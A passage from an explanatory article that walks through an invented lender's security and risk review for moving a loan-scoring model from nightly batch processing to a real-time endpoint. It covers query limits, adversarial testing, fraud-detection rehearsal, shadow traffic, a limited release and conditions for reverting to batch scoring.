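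The lender should set its limits before it sees the results, since a team that has nearly finished will find it easy to call 9 per cent acceptable. NIST's outline takes a similar approach to quality, under which organisations are not expected to deploy a model that misses the measures they have defined. If a step fails, the lender changes the design and repeats every step that the change affects.

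### The lender's reassessment

The lender proposes to put the endpoint on a private network and let its web application and one partner's website call it. It also wants to offer a quote tool that gives each verified person five quotes a day, and to pay every approval automatically. Management is willing to lose at most $40,000 in one attack before payments stop. The lender and the test results that follow are invented to show how the conditions work.

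The data flow step passes because the lender replaces the three checks missing from the new diagram. The nightly job compared all of a person's applications, stopped if the day's data looked wrong, and waited for staff to read the approvals. The lender will now check for duplicate applications after each decision but before payment. Hourly alerts will flag data that looks wrong, although some loans will go out before an alert, and the head of lending accepts this in writing. Instead of reading the approvals each morning, staff will review only loans to bank accounts opened within the past month, about 20 a day.

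**Callers and credentials.** Engineers find that the live feature lookup uses the nightly script's broad credential and that a developer's test token still works. They replace the credential and revoke the token. The partner has asked for the score along with each decision, but the lender refuses because exact scores would let the partner copy the model with 21 queries. For interfaces offered to outside customers, ETSI requires controls against such attacks and gives rate limits as an example, but even a strict limit would allow 21 queries. The step passes after these changes.

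**Rounds and volume.** From a suitable starting point, Kazoom and colleagues' label-only attack would need at most 80 queries. If each person can request five quotes a day, an attacker with 16 identities could send all 80 in one day. At $20 each, the stolen identities would cost $320, and a single loan brings in $2,000.

Cutting the quota to one quote a day would raise the cost to $1,600, which is still less than one loan. A skilled guesser might need only nine attempts, or $180 under the stricter quota. The lender concludes that any quota that suits honest visitors would leave the search profitable. It drops the quote tool from the first release, so an attacker has to experiment with real applications, one a day per person. He can still find a lie that works, so the step passes only if the rehearsal confirms that the payment controls limit the loss.

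**Adaptive queries.** Testers take 1,000 past applicants whom the model refused and let a program change their eight answers, with up to 80 queries per applicant. The program sees only whether the model approves or refuses, and uses each decision to choose the next change. At 200 milliseconds a query, the test takes less than four and a half hours. The lender has set a limit of 5 per cent.

The program gets 410 of the 1,000 applicants approved. When the endpoint takes income from applicants' payroll services instead of the form, the number falls to 90, which still fails. The same services can also supply how long each applicant has held their current job, and with both answers verified the program gets 30 approved, or 3 per cent. If the lender had tested only 200 applicants and seen 6 approvals, also 3 per cent, it couldn't have ruled out a true rate of 6 per cent.

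The step passes only if applicants without a payroll service submit documents for staff to check. ETSI recommends independent testers for this kind of work. This is sensible because the engineers who built the endpoint are likely to try the lies they have already thought of. ETSI also recommends checking whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system or help them reverse engineer it.

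**Slow inputs.** A logistic regression does the same arithmetic for every application, so testers look for slow inputs in the rest of the system. An employer name of 10,000 characters makes the fraud check take four seconds instead of 50 milliseconds. If the check handles one application at a time, one like this every four seconds would keep it constantly busy. Engineers limit employer names to 200 characters and repeat the test.

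The system passes the next step. Testers send 50 requests a second without a valid login, and the gateway rejects them before the feature lookup. Meanwhile, 99 per cent of legitimate requests still get an answer within 200 milliseconds. The number of machines stays within its cap, and so does the bill. When testers disconnect the credit bureau, applicants get a receipt and the endpoint makes no payments, as planned.

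**Detection and rollback.** One night, without warning the staff, testers submit a false application every ten minutes. They use bank accounts more than a month old, so the loans avoid the hold, and the payment system secretly withholds the money. After three hours, an alarm goes off because many borrowers have named the same employer. The night staff spend another 40 minutes trying to reach a manager before they stop payments. By then the endpoint has approved 22 false loans worth $44,000, and the step fails.

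The alarm worked correctly. Management gives the night staff permission to stop payments themselves, and in a second exercise they need five minutes, with a loss of 18 loans, or $36,000. Engineers then restore the previous model, feature code, cut-off and libraries in the test environment, run an old day's applications, and get the same decisions as before. The step now passes. ETSI's standard requires testing the incident and recovery plans, but only recommends being able to restore a known good state.

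The head of lending is responsible for the loss limit, the security team for the credentials and serving software, and the fraud team for the alarms and held payments. A risk manager who doesn't report to the team launching the endpoint makes the final decision. She has to provide what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes.

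She approves the endpoint without the quote tool and without scores for the partner. Income and time in the job must come from verified sources, and the endpoint must pass a trial on copied traffic and a limited release before it serves everyone.

### Copied traffic and limited release

For four weeks, the web app sends a copy of each loan application to the endpoint, while the nightly job and the staff still make the real decisions. The endpoint can't pay out loans, and applicants never see its answers. Because a second credit enquiry could harm an applicant's record, the lender arranges with the credit bureau not to count the extra lookup as one.

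The trial shows whether both versions make the same decisions. Suppose they disagree on 420 of the 35,000 applications in the first week. In 350 cases, the applicant's credit record changed between the afternoon and one in the morning, so both decisions were correct when the system made them. The other 70 differ because the two versions count missed payments differently. Engineers correct the live code, and the next three weeks produce no unexplained differences.

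The lender can't use copied traffic to test how attackers would learn from the endpoint's answers, because attackers never receive those answers. The trial still creates some of the new exposure, since the endpoint runs continuously and can read real credit records. The lender therefore has to finish the first two steps and a vulnerability scan before the trial begins, even though the launch comes later.

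The limited release gives instant decisions to a tenth of applicants, about 500 a day. The lender assigns people to the release using a secret code computed from their verified identity, so someone who applies again stays in the same group. An attacker with 100 identities can expect about 10 of them to reach the endpoint.

About 200 of these 500 applicants would normally get a loan. The lender caps automatic payments at 220 a day and leaves any further approvals for staff to handle the next morning. If honest applicants arrive as usual, an attacker can add about 20 loans, worth $40,000, before he reaches the cap. He could take more by applying early in the day, and the honest applicants after him would have to wait. Ordinary variation would also push approvals above 220 about once a fortnight.

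The release lasts two months so that everyone who borrows in the first four weeks reaches a first payment date. That gives about 5,600 loans to compare with some 50,000 from the nightly process over the same period. If 2 per cent of borrowers normally miss their first payment, a difference of more than about 0.6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The comparison also allows for events that would affect both groups, such as a factory closing.

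A good result is weaker evidence about attacks than about ordinary errors, because fraudsters may not have noticed the endpoint yet or may be waiting until it handles more money. The lender therefore gradually increases the share of applicants it sends to the endpoint, and raises the cap only after rehearsing again at the larger scale.

The approval for full use also lists the changes that would reopen the review: a new type of caller, a new live feature, a score in the answer, a higher quota, a higher limit on automatic payments, or retraining on live data. The quote tool would need its own review because it adds queries that don't end in a loan.

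### Conditions for returning to batch scoring

The lender decides in advance when to go back, because after launch it will have customers and revenue that depend on instant answers.

| What happens | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| One attack costs more than $40,000 | Stop automatic payments and return decisions to the nightly job and staff | The lender has closed the weakness and repeated the affected steps |
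| Borrowers in the release miss first payments at a rate more than 0.6 points above the nightly group | Return new applicants to the nightly job | Investigators have explained and corrected the difference |
| Attackers start exploiting a flaw in the serving software and no fix exists | Disconnect the endpoint | Engineers have installed a fix and replaced the endpoint's credentials |
| Staff can't finish reviewing held payments by the next morning for a week | Reduce the share of applicants in the release | The team has enough people for the larger number |

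These responses work only if the nightly job still runs. During the limited release, it runs every night for the other nine tenths of applicants. After full release, the lender could run it once a week on real applications and compare the results with the endpoint's decisions. The old system's broad credential remains a risk while the system is kept ready, but the lender can reduce that risk by enabling the credential only while the job runs. The lender also has to keep enough trained staff to read about 2,000 approvals in a morning, which may cost more than the machines.

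An attacker can still use what he learned from the endpoint after the lender returns to batch scoring. If he found that a certain combination of employer and loan amount gets a false application approved, it will also get past the same model in the nightly batch. For the first few weeks after the return, staff should search the nightly list for patterns from the attack, and the lender should change the model or the inputs it accepts before relying on either batch or real-time scoring again.
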